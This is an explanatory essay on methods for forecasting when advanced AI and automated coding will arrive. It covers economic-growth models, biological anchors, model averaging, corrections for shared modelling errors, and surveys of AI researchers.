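
Here $s$ reflects how strongly output feeds back into growth, and $\delta$ allows for steady decay or gain. Growth is exponential if $B$ is zero and speeds up as the economy expands if $B$ is positive, so $B$ has the same role as $\lambda-\beta$ in the equation for AI research. Shocks also affect everything that follows them. Roodman's plain-language account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), shows 20 simulated histories. In one, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

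His preferred estimate of $B$ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doublings took 13, 9, 6 years and so on, they would add up to about 41 years, and output would become infinite around 2060. The fitted model's median is earlier, 2047, because recent growth has been slower than the model implies.

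In Roodman's model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about $10^{-69}$. Roodman doesn't believe this, since physics rules out infinite output. Davidson's post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives a less extreme result, an even chance that annual growth reaches 30% by 2043.

Roodman gives the 2047 median a 95% range of 16 years either way. This range covers error in estimating the parameters but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. The median also ranged from 2041 to 2060 depending on whether he included figures from before 10,000 BCE and how often he sampled the years after 1950. It was 2022 when he used an older output series by the economist Brad De Long, which ended in 2000. The same equation gives 2175 when he fits it to population, and the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE when he fits it to output per person.

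Roodman also tested the model by fitting it only to data before a given date and then predicting the next observation. If the equation were right, the actual values would be scattered evenly across the predicted percentiles. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four observations since 1990 fell in low percentiles. The model closely tracks the overall rise since 10,000 BCE, but it doesn't account well for the Industrial Revolution or the steady growth of recent decades. Roodman called it the best statistical description of world economic history he had seen, though he joked that this meant little.

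He reads the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as the time new ideas take to spread, changes in people's behaviour, or the natural resources that production uses up. When he added resource depletion to a related model, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that another acceleration is possible, most plausibly through AI.

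An equation of this form has already failed as a forecast of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted it to population data, and it gave an infinite population on 13 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), their curve was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s, but population began to fall below it around 1993. The feedback had weakened because birth rates fell as societies grew richer, so higher output no longer led to more children.

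Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains that growth accelerated over 10,000 years because rising output added to the labour that produces ideas. Output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for the last 150 years because that link broke. On this account, AI could restore the link, because a richer economy can build more AI workers. Economic history thus gives some support to the assumption in takeoff models that growth can accelerate when output adds to the labour that produces ideas. It can't show how soon AI will be able to replace that labour.

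### Disputes over the economic record

Garfinkel (2020) argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data from before modern times are too poor to show a long acceleration. He traced widely used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Published estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but, as Roodman points out, they were copied and adjusted from one another, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate.

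Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, gave a calculation that shows how much can depend on one bad figure. Suppose the economy grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown $5^{10{,}000/1{,}700}$, or about 13,000-fold, in the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. But if the economy only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same method gives about 100-fold growth, which is much more believable. An error of a factor of two in the estimated size of the economy in the year 0 could remove the evidence that growth sped up before 1500.

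Garfinkel thinks a single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well. When he fitted a similar equation to population up to 1700, he got an exponent between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero would mean exponential growth, so this range allows for anything from no acceleration to quite a lot. Roodman objected that Garfinkel's paper mostly tests whether the exponent is 1, even though any positive exponent leads to infinity in finite time.

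Christiano agreed that the early data were weak but did not think this favours a one-off transition. He argued that without those data, forecasters fall back on their priors. He found continuous but noisy acceleration simpler than a series of separate modes, because the series needs more parameters. Garfinkel has a different prior, as he finds it hard to believe that one equation could describe foragers, farmers and industrial societies when their energy sources, transport and institutions differed so much.

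The practical disagreement is smaller than this suggests. Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in separate episodes and thinks there is a significant chance that those episodes are over. Garfinkel thinks that someone who counts two past jumps in the growth rate should put the chance of at least one more above 50%, but that figure has no deadline, so it isn't an estimate of the chance of a jump this century. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* adds that if Hanson is right about growth modes, growth may be slower than a continuous acceleration would imply until a new and perhaps much faster mode begins.

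To estimate the chance of a jump in the next few decades from past jumps, a forecaster has to choose a unit of time, which raises the reference class problem again. Christiano measures time in doublings of output, while Garfinkel's regressions give every calendar year the same weight. In Roodman's series, output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE. Suppose the forecaster counts the Industrial Revolution as the only big acceleration in that period. One jump in 12,000 years gives a chance of about 0.16% for the next 19 years. One jump in 15 doublings gives about 6%, roughly 40 times as much, for the next doubling, which would also take 19 years at the recent pace.

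### Sudden jumps in single technologies

World output combines thousands of technologies, so a sudden jump in one of them may not show up in the total. The research group AI Impacts searched for such jumps and measured each in years of progress at the earlier rate. If the record for the longest bridge had been rising by ten metres a year and a new bridge beat it by 500 metres, the jump would equal 50 years of progress. By 2020 the group had found ten events that clearly equalled more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. Nuclear weapons were among the ten. Explosives had improved slowly for centuries before the first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram.

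The study shows that long, steady trends sometimes break, whereas models based on time horizons mostly assume that AI's abilities will keep rising smoothly with time or effective compute. Because the study looked for likely cases, its count doesn't measure how often jumps happen in an ordinary technology. The atomic bomb also depended on a physical threshold, the critical mass, and the history of other technologies can't show whether AI has anything similar.

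*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* tries to answer that question by counting breakthroughs in AI itself. The last breakthrough before human-level AI may bring a large jump if only a few remain, but if there are many, each is probably a small step. The project counts three main approaches so far (knowledge engineering, deep search and deep learning) and perhaps ten times as many smaller breakthroughs. It would treat a similar number remaining as an intermediate case. But it has no settled definition of a breakthrough, so this count is not much more reliable than a direct guess about the size of the jump.

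### Research productivity in other fields

Takeoff models also assume a rate at which new ideas become harder to find, and researchers have measured this rate in other fields. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with its results in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

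The ratio $r$ from the takeoff models suggests that progress could accelerate despite this rise in research effort. Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, so $r$ is about 5, well above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. For the whole American economy, the same paper's estimates correspond to an $r$ of about 0.3. A takeoff modeller will therefore forecast an explosion using the value for chips but a slowdown using the value for the economy.

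The gap is partly because the two cases measure different things. Transistor density is a technical quantity, and doubling it doesn't double the value of what a chip can do. The economy-wide figure measures how much more people can produce from the same labour and capital. Software efficiency in AI looks more like chip density, but a takeoff model also has to account for how efficiency turns into useful research, and that step may have lower returns.

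The long record is also inconclusive. Even if ideas have become harder to find over the last 50 years, Roodman finds no clear trend of that kind in his data since 10,000 BCE. All of these measurements can help a modeller choose a range for how quickly ideas become harder to find. But they come from research by people, so they don't show how much AI labour adds when the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed.

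## Combining models and allowing for errors they share

A forecaster who finds more than one model credible has to combine them somehow. The usual way is a weighted mixture. Suppose three models put the chance of AC by 2030 at 80%, 50% and 20%, and the forecaster gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The combined probability is

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.59.$$

A Monte Carlo simulation picks a model at random, with probability equal to its weight, and then draws a date from that model. If the forecaster moves 0.2 of weight from the first model to the third, the 59% drops to 47%.

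A mixture averages the models' probabilities rather than their dates. Suppose one model spreads its probability of AC arriving evenly from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029, another spreads it evenly from 2036 to 2040, and both have equal weight. Averaging their medians gives 2033, a year in which neither model gives AC any probability of arriving. The mixture keeps both possibilities, with an 80% range from 2027 to 2039. Any date between 2029 and 2036 could be its median, so a list of probabilities by year is much more informative than the median.

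### Weights when every model may be wrong

The formal version of this procedure is *Bayesian model averaging*. For models $M_1, M_2, \dots$ and data $D$, the chance that the milestone arrives by date $t$ is

$$P(T \le t \mid D) = \sum_i P(T \le t \mid M_i, D)\,P(M_i \mid D).$$

The weight $P(M_i \mid D)$ is the probability that model $i$ is the true one, given the data $D$. The weights add up to 1, so the method assumes that one of the listed models is right.

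That assumption fails if, for example, a coin is fair but the only models on the list put the chance of heads at 60% and 35%. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weights and sees 100 heads in 200 tosses. The data are about 210 times as likely under the first model, so it ends up with 99.5% of the weight, and the forecast for the next toss is about 60%. The original equal mixture gave 47.5%, which was much closer to the truth. More data made the forecast worse because the method shifts nearly all the weight to the least wrong model, as if that model were correct.

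Statisticians can avoid this by choosing the weights that would have best predicted past outcomes, which is called stacking. For the coin, stacking gives the first model a weight of 0.6, and the mixture gives exactly 50%. But stacking needs many past outcomes of the kind the forecaster wants to predict, and there are none for AC. The weights in timeline forecasts therefore express the forecaster's judgement about how far to rely on each model.

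In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, for example, each forecaster chose weights for the three ways of setting the AC requirement (time horizon, coding uplift and revenue), and the group gave uplift the most weight. The forecasters find it easier to say how much uplift an AC would provide than what time horizon or revenue would correspond to one. They also expect the gain from uplift to grow more nearly exponentially than time horizon, though they acknowledge that time horizon is easier to measure. These are sensible reasons for relying on one method more than another, but none of them is a probability that the method is true.

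### Cotra's anchors and the error they shared

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) gives the best-documented weights in this field. Cotra defined TAI, or transformative AI, as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. She wasn't sure which fact about biology should set the training requirement, so she mixed six possibilities. One counts the computation a human brain does through childhood and early adulthood, and another counts the computation done over the whole evolution of nervous systems. A third, the genome anchor, gives the AI as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. The other three assume a neural network that runs on about as much computation as the brain, and differ in *effective horizon length*, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the AI was an improvement. This differs from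 METR's time horizon.

The table gives the weights and central requirements that Epoch AI reports in its guide to Cotra's work. The last two columns show how many years effective training compute would take to grow from GPT-3's level, about 10²³ operations, to each requirement at two constant rates.

| Anchor | Weight | Operations needed | Years at 3.6-fold a year | Years at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
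| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 9 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 16 | 9 |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 18 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 21 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 25 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 32 | 17 |
| More than any anchor implies | 10% | | | |

The anchors below the medium-horizon anchor have 30% of the weight and everything above it has 40%, so the median of the mixture falls within that anchor. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of the forecast after six years, finds that keeping only an anchor of roughly this kind barely changes the result. The odd-looking anchors widened the range but had little effect on the median.

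The anchors were also less independent than they appear in the table. The neural network and genome anchors, which together have 75% of the weight, use the same distribution for how much computation the AI needs to run. Cotra derived that distribution from an estimate for the human brain, which the lifetime anchor also uses. If the brain estimate were ten times too low, correcting it would raise the genome and lifetime requirements tenfold. It would raise the neural network requirements even more, because in her formula a larger network also needs more training data.

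The most consequential error was in the growth rate of effective compute, not in the anchors. According to the same review, Cotra and Davidson both expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. They were nearly right about spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when efficiency roughly tripled. In the table, correcting the growth rate brings the medium-horizon date forward by over nine years, about as much as switching from the long-horizon anchor to the short-horizon one. (Cotra's own dates were later than the 3.6-fold column implies, because she expected growth to slow.) When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

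*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the mistake to a single paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years, because she thought narrow benchmarks might exaggerate progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

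She had also reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all her anchors were too low. This allowed for shared error, but only in one direction and in one part of the model. Her mixture gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. Marius Hobbhahn, a later reviewer, argued that the range was too narrow because the model used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the fall in chip prices. With a distribution for each, the mixture would have given early dates more weight.

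A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the 2020 post that introduced Cotra's work, objected to mixtures for a different reason. Some readers averaged the date from her model with one from extrapolating world output, which the commenter compared to averaging a climate model with a line through past temperatures. The commenter thought forecasters should instead start from Cotra's framework and change or extend whatever they disagree with. Crox's recalculation supports this, since correcting known inputs helped more than averaging in a second model would have. But forecasters can only correct errors that someone has found, and averaging in a weaker model with different faults offers some protection against the rest.

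### Three methods that gave almost the same date

Kokotajlo narrowed his August 2026 range because methods based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for AC, and he found it striking that they agreed independently. In his favour, he chose the inputs before the group calculated the dates, so he couldn't adjust one method to match another.

How much this agreement is worth depends on whether the methods would go wrong together. If each of $k$ methods has a typical error of $\sigma$ and any two of the errors have correlation $\rho$, the typical error of their average is

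$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

Suppose each method is typically wrong by 18 months. Averaging three of them reduces the typical error to about 10 months if their errors are independent, but only to 17 if the correlation between their errors is 0.8. With that correlation, even averaging a hundred methods would leave an error of 16 months.

Close agreement can be a sign of shared error. Three independent methods with typical errors of 18 months would usually give dates many months apart. If they give nearly the same date, either each method is more accurate than the forecaster thought, their errors are correlated, or the match is luck. Kokotajlo's 80% range covers more than three years, so he doesn't claim any of the methods is accurate to within a few months.

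Whichever method sets the AC requirement, the same simulation calculates the date from the same projections of chips and staff. Halstead describes those projections as rough and notes that nobody had updated them since December 2025. The group's model currently has AI ability rising by 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 161. Suppose, for illustration, that the three methods placed AC at 178, 180 and 182 points. The dates would be 14, 15 and 17 months away at 15 points a year, or 20, 23 and 25 months away at 10 points a year. The three dates are close together at either growth rate, so their agreement doesn't help show which rate is right. METR's later report of faster progress at Anthropic concerned this shared part of the forecast.

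One person also chose the inputs for all three methods. The forecasters acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, although Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his uplift inputs. The revenue method, for example, required them to judge how fast revenue would grow. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and used a median of five- to sevenfold. If AC required 20 times today's revenue, it would arrive in 16 months at tenfold growth and 20 months at sixfold.

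Kokotajlo also counted a fourth method, which put AC in mid-2027 based on his judgment that events were moving at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The observed pace is new evidence, but the scenario's dates came from Kokotajlo himself. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that the timing roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team produced the timeline and takeoff forecasts published with the scenario late in the project, when changing the story's dates would have taken too much work, so the forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Their match with the scenario was therefore not separate evidence for the date.

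Kokotajlo had to guess what time horizon, uplift and revenue an AC would involve. If one of these guesses had been far off, the method that used it would probably have given a different date from the other two. The agreement between the three methods therefore makes a large error in a single guess less likely, but it doesn't rule out an error in all of them or in the pace of progress.

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the whole field. They think the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, although all the methods have serious limitations. But the methods are not fully independent, because people who answer surveys and bet on AI read the models, and all of them saw the same AI releases. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) argues more generally that counting the arguments for a conclusion doesn't work,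 because their assumptions almost always overlap.

### What climate researchers do about shared errors

Climate scientists have faced this problem for longer. Research centres around the world run dozens of models under the same conditions and compare the results. Many of these models are related. Norway's main model, for example, builds on an American one and uses much of its code. Models with little common code can still share errors. Through several generations of climate models, most have produced a second band of heavy rain over the Pacific south of the equator, where observations show much less. Averaging the results doesn't remove this error because most of the models make it.

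The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) allowed for this in its 2013 report. It took the range covering the middle 90% of model results for warming by the end of the century and described it only as "likely", which in its vocabulary means a probability of at least 66%. In effect, it assumed that the true warming could be much more likely to fall outside that range than the models implied.

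Timeline forecasters could discount their ranges in the same way, but they would have less evidence to work with. Climate researchers can compare each model with decades of measured temperature, rainfall and wind at thousands of places and see which models make the same mistakes, but nobody has comparable data on the errors of AC models.

### Allowing for the failure of a whole model

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a simple way to include this kind of doubt in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let $A$ mean that the argument or model behind a forecast is sound. The probability of an event $X$ is then

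$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(X \mid \text{not } A).$$

Suppose a model gives AC by 2030 a 70% chance. The forecaster thinks the model is 80% likely to be sound, and would put the chance at 20% without it. The result is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.6.$$

The paper was about tiny risks, for which the correction can be very large. A calculation might put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the calculation is flawed, the overall risk is about one in a million. The same reasoning applies to the $10^{-69}$ probability from Roodman's growth model, because the equation is far more likely than that to be wrong.

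For a probability like 70%, the effect is limited. With an 80% chance that the model is sound, the corrected probability must lie between 56% and 76%, whatever the forecaster believes about the case where the model fails. The probability for that case is hard to choose because it requires an opinion about AC that doesn't depend on the model. A rough reference class or general judgement can supply one. Leaving out the correction amounts to assuming that a faulty model would give the right probability anyway.

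The AI Futures Project's forecasters make such corrections by judgement. These are Lifland's for December 2025 and Halstead's for August 2026:

| Forecast | Model's output | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: median date for AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland: 90th percentile for AC | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland: AC to superintelligence within one year | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: AC to superintelligence within three years | 43% | 60% |
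| Halstead: AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| Halstead: AC by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Halstead's figures fit the formula with a 20% chance of model failure and, if the model fails, a 20% chance of AC by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035. They fit equally well with a 40% chance of failure and fallback probabilities of 45% and 65%. Someone with the first set of numbers trusts the model but would otherwise expect a long wait, while someone with the second has more doubts about the model but expects fairly short timelines either way. They would respond very differently to the discovery of a bug in the model.

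Lifland lengthened his timeline mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He had also lengthened the AI 2027 model's timeline, choosing a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder when the model gave December 2028. He later felt that this adjustment had been right, but he was judging it against his own newer opinion, since no superhuman coder had arrived.

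Lifland's takeoff adjustment goes the other way. He raised the probability of a takeoff in under three years from 43% to 60%, which a general allowance for model failure can't easily explain. Even if every failure meant a takeoff that fast, the chance of failure would have to be about 30%. He based the increase instead on particular omissions. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips and with the wider economy, and it doesn't let companies switch to research that needs less computation. He still expected that correcting unknown mistakes would make the predicted takeoff slower, but thought these omissions mattered more.

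Halstead turned similar opinions into rules for the simulation, in which takeoff ran from AC to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To allow for automated chip-making, he gave each run a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, each equally likely, so only a quarter of the runs that would have taken more than ten years can still do so. To allow for unknown delays, he also gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. These numbers are guesses too, but a critic can see them and change them one at a time, which isn't possible with an adjustment made by eye.

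### How large modelling errors have been

The AI Futures Project's replacement of its own model gives some idea of how large an allowance should be. With median inputs and superexponential growth, the AI 2027 time-horizon model put a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 model put it in December 2031. The group divided the difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
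| Less help from AI with research before full coding automation | 2 years |
| Including computation for experiments, as well as labour, in software progress | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in chips and staff | 1 year |
| New values for other inputs, mostly on time horizons | 1 year |

The first two rows, which account for three of the five years, are changes to how the model represents research. The first row includes the neglected diminishing returns and the bug in filling in research uplift. The group attributes only about 0.6 years, in the last row, directly to a new measurement, because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the group expected. The total would be about three and a quarter years instead of five if the old model had used exponential growth.

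The old model's range of dates showed none of this. When the group ran the new model with Lifland's inputs, it gave a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old model's median date. That chance had been 50% in the old model, and it fell mostly because the same people had thought harder about the equations.

Measured from April 2025, the wait nearly quadrupled, from 21 months to 80. A similar increase in Kokotajlo's August 2026 median wait of 15 months would put AC in about May 2031, a year after his 90th percentile. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the group had tested the newer model far more thoroughly, so Lifland made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes. We also can't tell from one replacement how often errors this large occur or which way they usually go, and Cotra's error was in the opposite direction.

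### Whether to publish one distribution at all

Every step so far has produced a single probability, such as 59% or 60%. Some people who work on uncertainty think forecasters who know this little shouldn't give one.

One argument for a single number is that decisions require weighing probabilities. A company choosing how much to spend on security has to weigh the chance of AC against the cost, and any choice it makes treats some probabilities as high enough to justify the spending and others as too low. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed in the early twentieth century that someone whose betting prices break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Others can also score a precise forecast later.

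Critics reply that a precise number doesn't show how it was reached. A 50% chance of heads for a well-tested coin looks the same as a 50% chance of AC that would have been 30% with other reasonable weights. Defenders can answer that a forecaster can also report how easily the number would change. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* does so by fitting a distribution to reviewers' probabilities of catastrophe from AI. The median is about 9%, but roughly a tenth of the distribution lies above 17%. For a single bet, only the distribution's average matters, so an equal chance that the right probability is 20% or 80% justifies the same stake as a plain 50%. But the real decision is often whether to wait for more information before betting, and the spread of the distribution does affect that.

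Isaac Levi, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), and Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), went further and let a person hold a set of probabilities. Suppose the evidence justifies giving each of the three models that gave 80%, 50% and 20% at least a tenth of the weight, but doesn't settle how to divide the rest. The probability of AC by 2030 can then be anything from 29% to 71%. Walley interprets the two ends as prices. The forecaster would pay up to 29 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AC arrives by 2030, would sell one for 71 cents or more, and needn't trade at prices in between.

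The main problem with sets of probabilities is that they often fail to settle a decision. If a precaution costs $4 million and prevents a loss of $10 million should AC arrive by 2030, it is worth buying when the probability exceeds 40%. A range of 29% to 71% falls on both sides of that threshold. Levi accepted this and let the decision-maker use a second rule, such as comparing worst cases. The expected loss without the precaution could be as high as $7.1 million, which is more than the $4 million cost, so this rule favours buying it. But the $7.1 million figure gives the most alarming model the largest weight allowed, and the limits on the weights are also chosen by judgement. A forecaster can keep most of the benefit of both approaches by publishing the mixture's 59% alongside the range of 29% to 71% that other defensible weights produce.

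The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence separately. Its likelihood terms stand for probabilities, while its confidence terms, from very low to very high, describe how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. A timeline forecaster using this system could give AC a 60% chance by 2030 with low confidence. Nobody can score the confidence rating or bet with it, and a reader may not know whether to act on the 60%. The rating can still help planners by showing which forecasts are likely to change, so that they can avoid irreversible commitments that depend on them. Counting agreement as a reason for confidence is riskier for AI than for climate, given how much the existing models share.

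Sarma and colleagues advise governments to focus less on the probabilities and use forecasts to build scenarios, as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a different investment policy would change a timeline, and planners to decide in advance what would make them reconsider. One trigger they suggest is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

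Planning with scenarios still requires probabilities. A government can't prepare for every conceivable future, so it needs at least a rough view of their chances to choose the "plausible" ones and divide a budget between them. The reviewers' best answer is that rough views are often enough, because plans for a demanding scenario tend to be useful in milder ones. That holds for measures such as monitoring AI research or protecting an AI company's systems from theft, which are worth having whether AC arrives in 2027 or 2040. The argument is less convincing for expensive measures that are useful only on short timelines, where the decision to take them would depend on whether the chance is 29% or 71%.

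## What disagreement among forecasters shows

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, and even forecasters who use the same model can differ by years. They may be predicting different events, putting different inputs into the same model, using models of different form, or giving different weight to evidence that no model includes. The reason matters because forecasters can quickly settle a difference over definitions, while a difference over the form of the model may last until AI does most AI research.

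### Two descriptions of full automation

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is the clearest case of forecasts that differ depending on how the event is described. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. All of them had recently published at one of six leading venues. In one part of the survey, 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In another, 774 estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply.

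Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached a 50% probability in 2047 for machines that could do every task and in 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain by a difference between the two events.

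Grace and colleagues don't know why the task and occupation questions got different answers. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. In the preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that people may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not tasks, or may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same misreading about adoption in their summary of the survey, which describes the occupation question as requiring economic deployment.

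The gap between the dates forecast for tasks and for occupations first appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of 352 researchers, and has been between 56 and 104 years in every round. The latest round took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. According to a Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and the survey team thinks it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at these venues.

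### Asking for a year or for a probability

The format of the question also matters. Half of the 2023 respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within a fixed number of years. Because the survey divided people at random, the two halves should have produced about the same curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers and found these medians:

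| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance within a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| Every occupation | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

When asked about tasks, people who named a year gave a 50% chance within 20 years, while people who named a probability gave a 50% chance within 40 years. In the averaged curves, the figures are 17 and 34 years. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers. Grace and colleagues weighted the two formats equally, so their 2047 estimate combines two sets of answers that differ by a factor of two.

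Adamczewski also combines tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This stops journalists from quoting only the earlier date, which he found they mostly did. He is only moderately confident that it is an improvement, and if respondents did picture two different events, 2073 is not a forecast of either. His other proposal, to show how widely individuals differ, is easier to accept. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Respondents seem not to have known this, since only 10% answered "a lot" when the survey asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date.

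### How Kokotajlo and Lifland differ

Kokotajlo and Lifland helped to write the same model and see the same data, so wording and data explain less of their disagreement. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's median for AC as mid-2028 and Lifland's as mid-2030. When a reader asked why they differed, Lifland started from Kokotajlo's median inputs and replaced them with his own, one after another:

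| Inputs | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| Time horizon doubles every 4.5 months instead of 4 | October 2028 |
| AC also needs an 80% horizon of 125 years instead of 1 year | December 2029 |
| All of Lifland's | November 2029 |

Differences between the model runs account for 17 months of the two-year gap between the forecasts. Two inputs explain all 17 months, and the effects of the other inputs nearly cancel out. The remaining seven months or so come from the adjustments each forecaster made by judgement.

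The required horizon matters most. Raising it from 1 year to 125 years adds 14 months in this model. That increase takes seven doublings, which would add 31 months if each took a constant 4.5 months, but the total is smaller largely because growth is superexponential.

Lifland says he expects the horizon trend to fall back further towards its older, slower pace than Kokotajlo does. A few more measurements from METR could settle that. Their disagreement about the horizon requirement is harder to settle, because it is partly about what an AC has to do. Lifland writes on the AI Futures Project's site that Kokotajlo thinks an AC can be less reliable and that the tasks it must automate are shorter, in part because the two count parallel work differently. If 100 programmers finish a project in a year, one forecaster might call it a one-year task and another a 100-year task, and more data on AI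 won't settle which count to use.

Another reader objected to the AC milestone itself, because no company will ever have to choose between its programmers and its AI. Losing all the programmers could be a catastrophe, a setback or no loss at all, and it is unclear where on that scale AC lies. Kokotajlo and Lifland could therefore watch the same company in 2028 and disagree about whether AC had arrived. The AI Futures Project accepted the criticism but said the alternatives it had considered seemed worse.

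For the period after AC, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree mostly about how quickly AI improves at research taste. Kokotajlo's median for this input was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Using Lifland's value in Kokotajlo's version of the model lengthens the time from AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. In August, after the early results on AI taste from P-Zero Research, Lifland raised his value to 2.3, which closed about a fifth of the gap. Kokotajlo left his unchanged. Disagreements over inputs ought to shrink as evidence arrives, as this one did slightly.

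### Different models, and evidence outside any model

Disagreements about the form of a model often become visible only in forecasts of what happens after AI automates research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer of AI, but their predictions diverged from that point on. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. This may be because company staff know things that outsiders don't, or because people who expect explosive growth are keener to work at these companies. Interviews can't separate these explanations. If company researchers also expect earlier dates, the large surveys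 will skew towards later dates because they include too few of them.

The 2023 survey shows the same lack of agreement on takeoff. The median respondent gave about an even chance that a particular argument for fast takeoff was broadly correct, namely that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession two years after machines could do every task, and a 60% chance after 30 years.

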